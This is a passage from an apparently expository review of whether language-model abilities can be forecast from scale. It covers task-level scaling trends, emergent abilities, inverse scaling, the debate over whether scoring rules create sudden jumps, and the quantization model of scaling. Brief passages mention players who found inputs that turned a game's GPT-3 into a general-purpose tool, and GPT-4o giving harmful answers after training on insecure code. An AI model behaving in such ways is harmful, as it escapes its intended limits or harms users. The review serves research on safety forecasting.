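| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for instance rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then climbs steeply |

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. This is compatible with the accurate forecasts of the average for the same models, because Gadre and colleagues averaged over selected tasks and because irregularities in single tasks can cancel out.

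The figure of 39% depends on which models the researchers plotted. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's models with a second set, from Magnusson and colleagues (2025). On BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions about a passage, the second set showed no trend, but it covered only a narrow range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show a trend. Some of the 28 irregular tasks may likewise prove regular over a wider range, but that would not help a forecaster who has only the small models.

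The relation between loss and test scores can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted HellaSwag scores for models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups lay on the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on code.

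Each pair of graphs showed the same models and test scores, and only the horizontal axis differed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama includes code, while C4 consists of filtered English web pages. A model trained on C4 has to be larger, or train for longer, to predict code as well as one trained on RedPajama, and it will then also be better at reading English. A developer who compares training data by loss could therefore choose the worse collection if the loss is measured on unsuitable text.

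Details of the test matter as well. Both sets of models were tested on ten of the same tasks, and the trends clearly differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's setup but improved cleanly in Magnusson's. The setups differed in model design, prompt wording and the number of answer choices, among other things, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. Lourie, Hu and Cho had to exclude another task because an early version of the testing software listed the wrong answers as correct, an error that could not have been found by fitting a scaling law to the scores.

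Lourie, Hu and Cho say only that forecasts for single tasks are unreliable "under current practice". They point out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, and that training them became routine as techniques improved. They also relied on data from only two projects, which may share faults, possibly including poor tuning. Gadre and colleagues, for example, tuned their small models on one mixture of text with 20 tokens per parameter, then kept the same settings for other data and longer runs.

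Later that year, a team at Apple showed that better practice can make forecasts of test results more accurate. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) kept the mixture of training data and the number of tokens per parameter fixed. They fitted accuracy directly to compute, an approach that Patel and colleagues also attribute to Owen (2024). For each benchmark, they assumed that the negative logarithm of accuracy, corrected for guessing, falls as a power law in compute. Their fits predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for fitting, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss did worse in their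 tests, because the errors of the two steps compound.

The errors Krajewski and colleagues report look smaller than those in Gadre's table partly because the units differ. They missed HellaSwag by 3.0 points when accuracy was around 80%, which is about 15% of the error rate and still better than Gadre's 26% to 82%. But they extrapolated over a shorter distance and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy to fit. Their results show that a developer can forecast many individual tasks once smaller models have begun to make progress on them.

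Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how much knowing the exact loss would help a forecaster. For each of 66 tasks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy, then predicted each new model's accuracy from its true loss. The predictions still missed by 3.56 points on average. On HellaSwag, the curve reduced the error to 4.0 points, from 6.6 for always guessing the earlier models' average score. On MMLU, the reduction was only from 3.9 points to 3.6. Errors were about four times as large for new families of models as for new runs of familiar ones.

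Some of this error probably comes from the training data, since Hu and colleagues fitted each curve to models trained on 24 different datasets. But they also found a weakness in the average loss. They trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's test scores from its early scores and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens. This network made better forecasts than an otherwise similar one that was given only the average of those probabilities.

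## Which abilities have appeared without warning?

Loss helps forecasters least when small models do no better than guessing at a task and a larger model suddenly does well. By 2022, researchers had reported dozens of such cases, in areas including arithmetic, word puzzles and exam questions. Other abilities grew gradually but still surprised people because nobody had tested for them.

### How Wei and colleagues gathered cases

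Wei and colleagues searched the literature on existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted the scores they found against training compute. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed close to random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above chance.

Many of Wei and colleagues' cases involve few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve a new problem without any change to its parameters. They also counted techniques that helped large models but did nothing for small ones or made them worse. For example, training models to follow instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

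Abilities have appeared at very different scales. Training a model to write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters and about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took about 28,000 times as much compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change, so more scale was enough.

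### The three classic examples

Ganguli and colleagues illustrate sudden gains with what have become the standard examples.

| Test | Models | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
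| Writing programs | Google's program-synthesis models | 6% at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on addition or programming. Between GPT-3's two largest sizes, accuracy at addition rose by about 19 percentage points for each doubling of parameters, compared with only about 6 or 7 points per doubling for the gains on MMLU and programming. The programming result counts as abrupt because scores had hardly changed over the previous hundredfold increase in model size.

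It is also hard to say at what model size an ability begins. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes GPT-3's multi-digit addition as roughly random up to 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition and subtraction begin at 13 billion, where GPT-3 got 8% of the additions right, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. The answer depends on the number of digits and on how far above zero a score must be to count.

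### Two hundred curves

A forecaster cannot learn from famous examples how common sudden gains are. BIG-Bench is a better guide, since its contributors submitted tasks of many kinds. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They could not classify eight, for reasons such as too few questions. The following totals for the other 202 come from counting the entries in their published lists.

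| How scores change as models grow | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improve gradually | 58 | 29% |
| Stay near chance, then improve abruptly | 67 | 33% |
| Stay near chance at every size | 45 | 22% |
| Beat chance, but waver without following scale | 27 | 13% |
| Get worse | 5 | 2% |

Gradual improvement is somewhat rarer here than the 39% that Lourie, Hu and Cho later found on other tasks.

Knowing the type of task hardly helps to predict how scores will change with scale. Contributors to BIG-Bench had tagged their tasks with keywords, and Wei and colleagues checked which tags went with abrupt gains. They found no clear trend overall. The share of tasks with abrupt gains was highest for analogical reasoning, distinguishing word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was relatively low for arithmetic and mathematics, which had supplied some of the earliest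 examples. Even the format of a task can matter. BIG-Bench contains two versions of BBQ Lite, a test of social bias, and scores improve gradually on one and get worse on the other.

Size alone does not explain the abrupt gains. Performance on 42 of the 67 tasks stayed near chance until PaLM. On 14 of these, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion), had not. The PaLM model also used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that one reason may be PaLM's training data, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's. A forecaster who knew only the model's size would have had no reason to expect these gains.

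### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Only five of the 202 BIG-Bench tasks got worse with scale, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find more of them, with up to $250,000 in prizes. Entrants submitted a set of text-completion problems, an argument for why the task mattered and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes had scored. The contest shows that inverse scaling exists, but it is weak evidence of how common it is, because entrants could see the trend before they entered.

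Some of the declines soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of PaLM on 11 tasks from the contest. When the largest PaLM model was included, scores still got worse on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved on one. Scores may have recovered because these prompts also contain an easier, misleading task. A small model would be able to do neither task, a medium-sized one would do the misleading task, and a large one would learn to ignore it. The contest's organizers report reversals on seven tasks but have reservations about three of them.

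Models can still perform poorly on a task after their scores begin to recover. On many of the tasks with U-shaped curves, the largest model did about as badly as the smallest or worse, and even the best model often scored close to chance. Adding solved examples to the prompt or asking for intermediate steps could change the trend on the four tasks where scores kept falling, but most users do not supply solved examples.

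Forecasters therefore cannot rely even on the direction of a trend. One task from this contest was Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the decline. On another task, scores improved with scale at first and then got worse. The second case is more worrying for safety, because tests on small models would have been reassuring.

### Abilities that people noticed late

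The abilities in this group were surprising because of when people looked for them. They include few-shot learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, which are Bowman's examples from GPT-3.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also appeared abruptly. On mathematical word problems, asking LaMDA for intermediate steps did not beat asking for just the answer until about 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who had tested the technique only on small models would have concluded that it did not work. Few-shot learning let GPT-3 beat the best specialized systems on PIQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but Wei and colleagues note that scores on such tests had risen smoothly with scale. They describe the result as a change in how researchers viewed language models, because researchers began to expect one general model to do the work of many specialized ones.

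An ability can also appear in a product built for another purpose. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately looked for an unnoticed ability by testing whether a language model could predict which defendants would reoffend. They used the records of more than 7,000 people. Each prompt gave a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The researchers put 50 randomly chosen cases, with the correct answers, before this question. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" with what the defendant had done. A second version of the prompt also stated the defendant's race.

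Stating race in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, which was close to that of COMPAS, but it widened the racial gap in the largest model's false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 1.5 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times as often when the prompt stated it. In the earlier experiment with human subjects, including race made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness.

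The largest model was more unequal than COMPAS but made this kind of error less often, for 30% of Black and 12.6% of white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The model's rates imply a ratio of about 2.4, slightly above the published 2.21.) On another measure of fairness, the ratio of overall accuracy between the two groups, the models showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues warn that no algorithm can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and that records of this kind contain errors and biases. They think the model picked up racial bias from both its pretraining and the 50 cases in the prompt. Its accuracy may come from the same two sources. If so, turning a general model to this use takes little effort, and the model may have been much worse at the task without the examples.

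The same team also tested the models on film ratings. Given a person's age, gender, occupation and earlier ratings, the models had to predict how many stars, from one to five, the person would give another film. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 stars for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. The largest model was slightly more accurate than a simple method based on average ratings (0.98) but much less accurate than the best specialized systems (0.82). If the trend continued, a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match those systems.

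BIG-Bench also has a film-recommendation task, which uses multiple-choice questions, and it is one of the five on which scores got worse with scale. The format may not fully explain the opposite results, because the two tests also used different models. But someone who had run only the BIG-Bench test would have concluded that larger models were worse at recommending films, when Ganguli and colleagues found that they were better.

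### How good is the evidence for sudden gains?

The evidence for abrupt gains comes from few models. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, but the largest used 14 times as much compute as the second largest. That gap was 43-fold for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla. PaLM had only three sizes, with compute increasing roughly eight or nine times from each size to the next.

A smooth curve can look like a jump across such gaps. If the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a line through the two largest GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition, 8% and 80%, implies about 0.9% for the model with 2.7 billion parameters. This agrees with the published figure of under 1%. On the same line, a model with about 48 billion parameters, halfway between the two largest on a logarithmic scale, would have got 37% of the sums right, but OpenAI's published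 series had no model near that size. The curve would not have helped a forecaster much at the time, since fitting it with only the models below 6 billion parameters would have meant relying on scores of less than 1%.

LaMDA provides better evidence because it has 13 sizes, with steps of about fivefold or less between the largest ones. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, its scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 68 billion parameters. However, the larger models also trained on more text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

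Each point on these graphs is a single trained model, so the graphs can't show how much depended on luck. The updated version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments on this by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each scale on counting and addition. They changed only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. Near the scale where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with scale. A graph with one run per size could therefore show either a sharp jump or a steady rise, depending on chance.

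Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, after resetting part of each model and training it further with 80 random seeds. Repeating this at the scale of GPT-3 would require paying for hundreds of very large training runs. The result makes it doubtful that any threshold in Wei's list is exact, but it also suggests that the jump in a single series of models can be real.

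Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed much larger samples, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. Scores changed continuously with model size, though they did not always rise. But the models differed in design and training, and if each family's scores jump at a different size, pooling the families will smooth out the jumps. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the field as a whole than about the next model from one developer.

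The choice of cases is another weakness. Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, published a running list and invited readers to email him any he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, 67 of these came from BIG-Bench. The list shows that sudden gains occur across many subjects, but it leaves out abilities that grew gradually, so we can't tell from the total of 137 how often to expect a jump.

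The BIG-Bench figure of one in three avoids that problem but depends on human judgement. Wei and colleagues set no numerical limit for "near-random" because they thought any limit would also be subjective. Berti and colleagues note that the BIG-Bench team had singled out a periodic table task for its marked breakthrough, yet Wei and colleagues classed it as gradual improvement. One task they labelled abrupt, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance alone could make a modest gain look like a leap. These problems are separate from the dispute over whether the scoring rules create the jumps.

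### How the word "emergent" has widened

Wei's definition of emergent abilities compares smaller models with larger ones. Berti and colleagues use it for most of their survey, but they also call planning and self-reflection emergent abilities of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They report that one such model, OpenAI's o1, scored 83.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 13.4% for the earlier GPT-4o. This large gain came with a new kind of training and more computation per answer, so it does not show the effect of increasing size alone.

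Some of these behaviours were intended. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers rewarded models for longer answers with explicit intermediate steps. The models began to backtrack, check their own work and try alternative approaches. The researchers had designed the reward to encourage exploration, so they should have expected the general direction, though the details may have surprised them.

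For harmful behaviour, Berti and colleagues drop model size from the definition and call an ability emergent if it "develops implicitly". This definition covers some real surprises, such as GPT-4o giving harmful answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time after researchers trained it to write insecure code. But pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so nearly everything else a base model can do also counts as emergent, including skills that improve steadily and that a developer could have forecast.

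*Large Language Models and Emergence* sets out a stricter test, which the survey favours. An ability counts as emergent only if researchers can find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains it, and can change the behaviour by intervening on that mechanism. Researchers have such evidence for a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested. Because the test requires examining a trained model, it can show that an ability is emergent only after some model has it.

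## Is the suddenness produced by the way abilities are measured?

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei listed from BIG-Bench appear under one of two scoring rules. Exact string match gives a point only if the model's whole answer matches the expected text. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Neither rule gives credit for a nearly right answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such rules, rather than sudden changes in the models, produced many of the reported jumps.

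According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench team had already seen abrupt leaps disappear when scoring gave partial credit, and Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on a test's answers usually fell smoothly even where accuracy jumped. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned these observations into an argument with testable predictions.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose models get steadily better at predicting each token of an answer as they grow. If a model gets any one token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* tokens of an answer right with probability p^n. For ten-token answers, this gives the following results.

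| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising the per-token accuracy *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average ten-token answer and adds about 3 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors but adds 32 points. Someone who plotted only exact matches would think the ability appeared in the second step. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this score with token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. For an answer of *n* tokens, this distance is roughly *n*(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as *p* rises.

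A test can also be too short to detect a low success rate. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero in about nine out of ten tests of 100 questions, because 0.999^100 is about 0.90. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With a shorter test, the researcher may well conclude that the model can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the apparent suddenness to the wide gaps in size between the largest models.

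If a multiple-choice question has two options and the probability a model gives the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. But this makes the score on a whole test jump only if many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model size. If they cross at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

The formula p^n explains only part of GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% at adding three-digit numbers. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the chance of getting each digit right rose from 43% to 93%. That is less than a tenfold increase, but still a large gain between two neighbouring model sizes. By the same formula, the loss on the answers fell from 2.5 to 0.22, so it roughly halved with each doubling of parameters, while ordinary loss fell by about 5%.

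Longer answers do not make the rise any steeper in the model that Schaeffer and colleagues use as an illustration. They assume that the loss per token is a power law in the number of parameters *N*, which makes the accuracy

e^(−n(c/N)^k)

where *c* and *k* are positive constants. On a logarithmic axis, increasing *n* moves this curve towards larger models without changing its shape. Long answers look abrupt because the flat start of the curve then falls within the range of models that researchers have tested. How steeply the curve rises depends on *k*, which sets how fast the loss on the answers falls. The scoring rule can therefore explain why GPT-3's skill at addition seemed to come from nowhere, but the skill itself also improved unusually fast.

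### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four of OpenAI's publicly available GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, as p^n implies.

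This is good evidence that the small models had some of the skill and that exact matching on a short test had hidden it. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next one and nobody could see what happened in between. Berti and colleagues also object that the graph with the additional questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Such an axis is suitable for showing that low scores are not zero, but the last step is still large. Berti and colleagues add that Schaeffer's team claimed only a "qualitative" match with the formula and gave no statistical test of it.

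For BIG-Bench, the researchers had to work from published results. They calculated an "emergence score", the gap between a model family's best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence on this measure, and only 4 did according to Wei's hand-made labels. But Berti and colleagues report that the team counted only scores above 100, which is a strict limit. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of 8.5.

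The 92% figure is also hard to interpret by itself. If most BIG-Bench tasks use these two rules, most abrupt gains will appear under them even if the rules do not cause the gains. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other scores seldom jump. They also warn that with more than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, some jumps will probably appear by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to about 90,000.

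The researchers deliberately created jumps in image models. They trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump on its own, but not that this happened with any particular ability of a language model.

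Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, was less careful in its news item *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which dropped the question mark from the paper's title and reported that, according to the researchers, large language models are not greater than the sum of their parts.

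### When only the whole answer is useful

Partial credit means little to a person who needs a complete answer. A program with one wrong token may not run. Berti and colleagues describe a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and writes 2724 instead of 9724. The token edit distance is only one, but the sum is off by 7,000. For someone who needs correct sums, a model that gets 74% of them right is useful in a way that one that gets 0.1% right is not, even if both belong to the same smooth trend.

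Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a task may depend on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. On some tasks, those judgements probably have none. A translation with one awkward word is nearly as useful as a perfect one, so partial credit may describe its value better than exact matching.

This objection does not refute the argument about what causes the jumps. Token edit distance can be a poor measure of whether someone should rely on a model's arithmetic and still be a good early sign that the model is learning to add. But the objection does mean that a jump can matter to users and regulators even when the scoring rule fully explains it.

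### A threshold under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The researchers, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

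On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese collection of exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On these four, all three models did no better than chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and they stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

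Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

The Brier score fell somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about which answers are correct, and the models in the study did not get below 0.75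 until they passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues use the same reasoning against one of Schaeffer's results. Schaeffer's team had rescored Google's LaMDA models on four BIG-Bench tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores are averages over the number of answer options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest model beat these values. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models getting closer to the level of guessing. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown emergence under the original scoring rule either.

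A similar problem affects the loss on correct answers. Du and colleagues discuss an earlier finding by Xia and colleagues that the perplexity of the correct option fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and the two separated only at the end of training. A model that is learning what answers generally look like will assign a higher probability to all the options, whether or not it can identify the right one. A smooth score may therefore measure a different skill from the one that improved suddenly.

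The threshold finding also has limits. Du and colleagues did not apply continuous measures to GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution and the p^n argument should matter most. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for their training text and tokens. It is also unclear why these four benchmarks behave differently. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so the format alone cannot be the reason. Du and colleagues suggest that the four are harder.

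Their graphs also show that scores climb gradually, rather than leap, after the loss falls below 2.2. A forecaster would have missed when the improvement would begin, because earlier scores gave no sign of it. A scaling law could have predicted when a model would reach a loss of 2.2, but the researchers had to train models past that value to learn that it mattered.

Other evidence for real jumps varies in quality. Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which Wei and colleagues found jumps despite partial credit, including a periodic table task and translation from French to English. Steinhardt (2022) also reported a jump in French-English translation, measured by the BLEU score, which compares short sequences of words with a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself an abrupt measure. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no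 four-word sequences to match.

Experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe, avoid this difficulty. The team mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. Learning changed sharply with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture, even when the team measured it by loss. The differences between random seeds that Zhao and colleagues found near a threshold also persisted under a continuous score.

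### Why multiple-choice results are hard to predict

In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how a model's probabilities are turned into its score on a multiple-choice test. Using five families of models and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute.

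Software usually scores such a question in several steps. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct option, out of all the text it could produce. It converts this to an ordinary probability and divides by the total probability of all the options to get the correct option's share. Finally, it checks whether that share is the largest. The invented example below shows how a model can improve on the first measure and do worse on the last.

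| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 1% | 4% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 5%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Correct option's share of the total | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option four times the probability, but it also gives much more probability to one of the wrong options. A forecaster who predicted the correct option's 4% exactly would still not know whether the model would get the question right.

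On ARC-Challenge, the harder science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to an ordinary probability did not change the rank correlations, because the order of the models stayed the same. After the researchers divided this probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The Brier score changed little, and accuracy weakened the correlations further. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

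In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo said that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting, and the Brier score was one of their main examples. But the later results show that a continuous score can still be hard to predict, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. These probabilities tend to rise together as compute grows, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude.

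Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these variations do not simply cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is competing with the correct answer. That may be true, but total benchmark scores can still be predictable. Krajewski and colleagues forecast benchmark accuracy quite well once the smaller models had clearly beaten chance. The later Schaeffer paper is more convincing about why results on individual questions are erratic. It covers only multiple-choice tests, and the researchers looked for patterns in complete sets of results rather than using smaller models to predict the results of larger ones.

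### Smooth in hindsight

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) define emergent abilities by sharpness (abrupt gains) and unpredictability (unforeseen gains). McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, also distinguishes the two, listing discontinuities among the objective characteristics of emergence and unpredictability among the subjective ones.

The metric argument is a strong challenge to claims that abilities appear suddenly, but much weaker support for the claim that they can be predicted. A jump in exact-match accuracy is not enough to prove that anything changed suddenly inside a model, so researchers should check other scores and use larger tests before they claim a jump. The GPT-3 experiments confirmed predictions about scoring rules using models that OpenAI had already trained, but did not predict the score of a model that did not yet exist.

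A score that rises smoothly is also easier to find once the results are known than to choose in advance. Someone who tries about 40 scoring rules may well find, by chance, one that makes a known jump look gradual, but a forecaster has to choose the task and the score before seeing the larger model's results.

Even when a forecaster chooses the right score to predict, small errors in the prediction grow when it is converted into the share of whole answers that are right. For a ten-token answer, predicting that a model will get each token right with probability 0.93 instead of 0.97 changes the forecast from 74% to 48%. For a 100-token answer, predicting 0.97 instead of 0.99 changes it from 37% to 5%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the forecaster also needs to know how errors cluster. If each token is right with probability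 0.9, 35% of ten-token answers would be wholly right with independent errors, but 90% would be if all the errors fell in the same answers.

The argument gives forecasters some reason for optimism. If a small model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a large enough test will detect this, and forecasters may have a trend to extend. On MMLU, however, the models that Du and colleagues trained showed no sign of progress before the threshold, even under continuous scores, so forecasters would have had to look for warning signs outside the test results.

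## How can a smooth loss hide sudden gains in single skills?

The loss averages over every token in a large sample of text, so a model can gain a skill without visibly changing the loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by 0.00005. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how a smooth curve could be the sum of many such gains, or why a test score might stay flat for a long time and then rise, and more than one may be right.

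### Skills that a model learns whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that what a language model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list. They assume that a model either has a piece or lacks it, that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that how often the pieces help to predict text follows a power law, as word frequency roughly does.

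Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The probability that a randomly chosen token depends on skill *k* is

p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one skill. The loss on the token is *b* if the model lacks the skill and *a* if it has it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills therefore has an average loss of

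L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large *n*, the sum of k^−(1+α) over the unlearned skills is close to the area under the same curve from *n* onwards, which is n^−α/α. This gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)/(αζ(1+α)) × n^−α

So the loss above its floor, *a*, is a power law in the number of skills learned.

If α = 0.5, the skills a model still lacks after learning 100 affect about 7.7% of tokens. After it has learned 10,000, the missing skills affect about 0.77%. The remaining loss has fallen tenfold along a smooth curve, even though the model learned each of the 9,900 new skills suddenly. The thousandth skill helps with about one token in 83,000, and learning it removes only 0.05% of the remaining loss. Nobody would notice that drop on a graph of the loss, but the model would go from failing a test of that skill to passing it.

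Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so *n* grows in proportion to *N* and the exponent for parameters is α. They also assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so the rarest skill it can learn is the one that just reaches that minimum in the training data. This makes *n* grow as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data is α/(1+α). With α = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 skills takes 100 times the parameters but 1,000 times the data.

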